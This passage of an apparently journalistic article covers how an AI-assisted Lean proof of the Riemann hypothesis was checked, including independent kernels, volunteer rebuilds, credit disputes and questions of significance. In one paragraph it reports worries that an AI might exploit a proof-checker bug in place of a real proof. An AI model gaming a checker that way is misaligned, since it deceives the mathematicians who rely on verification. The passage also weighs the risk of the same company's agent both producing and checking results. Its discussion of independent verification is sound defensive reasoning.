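The communities issued their certificate before all the tests had finished. They listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that the kernel was still running on the morning of 22 November. This left little doubt about the proof, because Lean's own checker had already accepted every file separately, and the independent checkers had accepted the entire proof.

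### What needed experts and what did not

Much of this work required no mathematical judgement. Sutherland published the exported proof, digital fingerprints that show whether a copy is identical, and the commands to repeat the main checks. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space could run the commands without knowing what the zeta function is.

But the repeated builds add less evidence than the number of volunteers suggests. Dozens of people who run the same program on the same files will all reproduce any fault in that program, so only separately written checkers protect against a fault in Lean itself. The volunteers' agreement does help to rule out a broken computer, a doctored file or a false report, which is useful when a company has an interest in the result. Maier notes that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, although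 Alpöge rejected the cynical interpretation of the timing.

Experts had been working on those checkers long before November. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that powerful AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and several bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone had asked it to. In late July, he began work with Claude on a checker that would justify each of its own steps. He abandoned it because it was too slow, but reused some of the ideas. He had only just created con-leche when the Riemann proof appeared. A separate effort to verify the lean4lean checker had been under way for years.

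Experts also had to interpret the failures. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with a recent release of Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one of its features. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. An inexperienced volunteer might have reported either result as a flaw in the proof, and a crowd could have spread the error before anyone explained it.

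Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the same company's AI helped both produce and check the proof. People could run the same checkers on the published files themselves, so they did not need to trust the agent's account of the results. If they had needed to, the overlap would have been a serious weakness. Agents like this could let people with less expertise operate complicated tools, as long as others can repeat the checks without the agent.

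The Riemann proof attracted dozens of volunteers within a day, while many of OpenAI's results had no systematic check after five weeks. The problem's fame probably explains part of the difference, as it did for Deolalikar's manuscript in 2010. It also helped that experts had already vetted the formal statement. But the quick certification of one correct proof doesn't show how often the same process would accept a wrong one.

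### Understanding, credit and significance

A certificate shows that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Alpöge had said that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he planned to write a proper account and give talks. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them with much more confidence. But they need to understand the new proof's methods before they can use them on other problems.

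Lean also does not check who deserves credit. In First Proof's second round, three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a 2025 paper by Richard Schwartz. Two of them used the same labels, T, B, D and H, without citing the paper. The referees accepted the mathematics but wrote that a journal would probably reject one of these solutions immediately if a human had submitted it. Lay checkers could spot matching labels, but only if someone first told them which paper to compare.

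Other disputes over credit cannot be settled by checking the proof, because they concern events the proof does not record. Information Age reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI denies this.

A certificate also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs in OpenAI's release cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI models produced that ranking. Leech and colleagues call the significance of the zeta-function result unprecedented if true, but also quote a comment that there was "nothing much" original in its proof. Lean would accept a correct formal proof regardless of its importance or originality.
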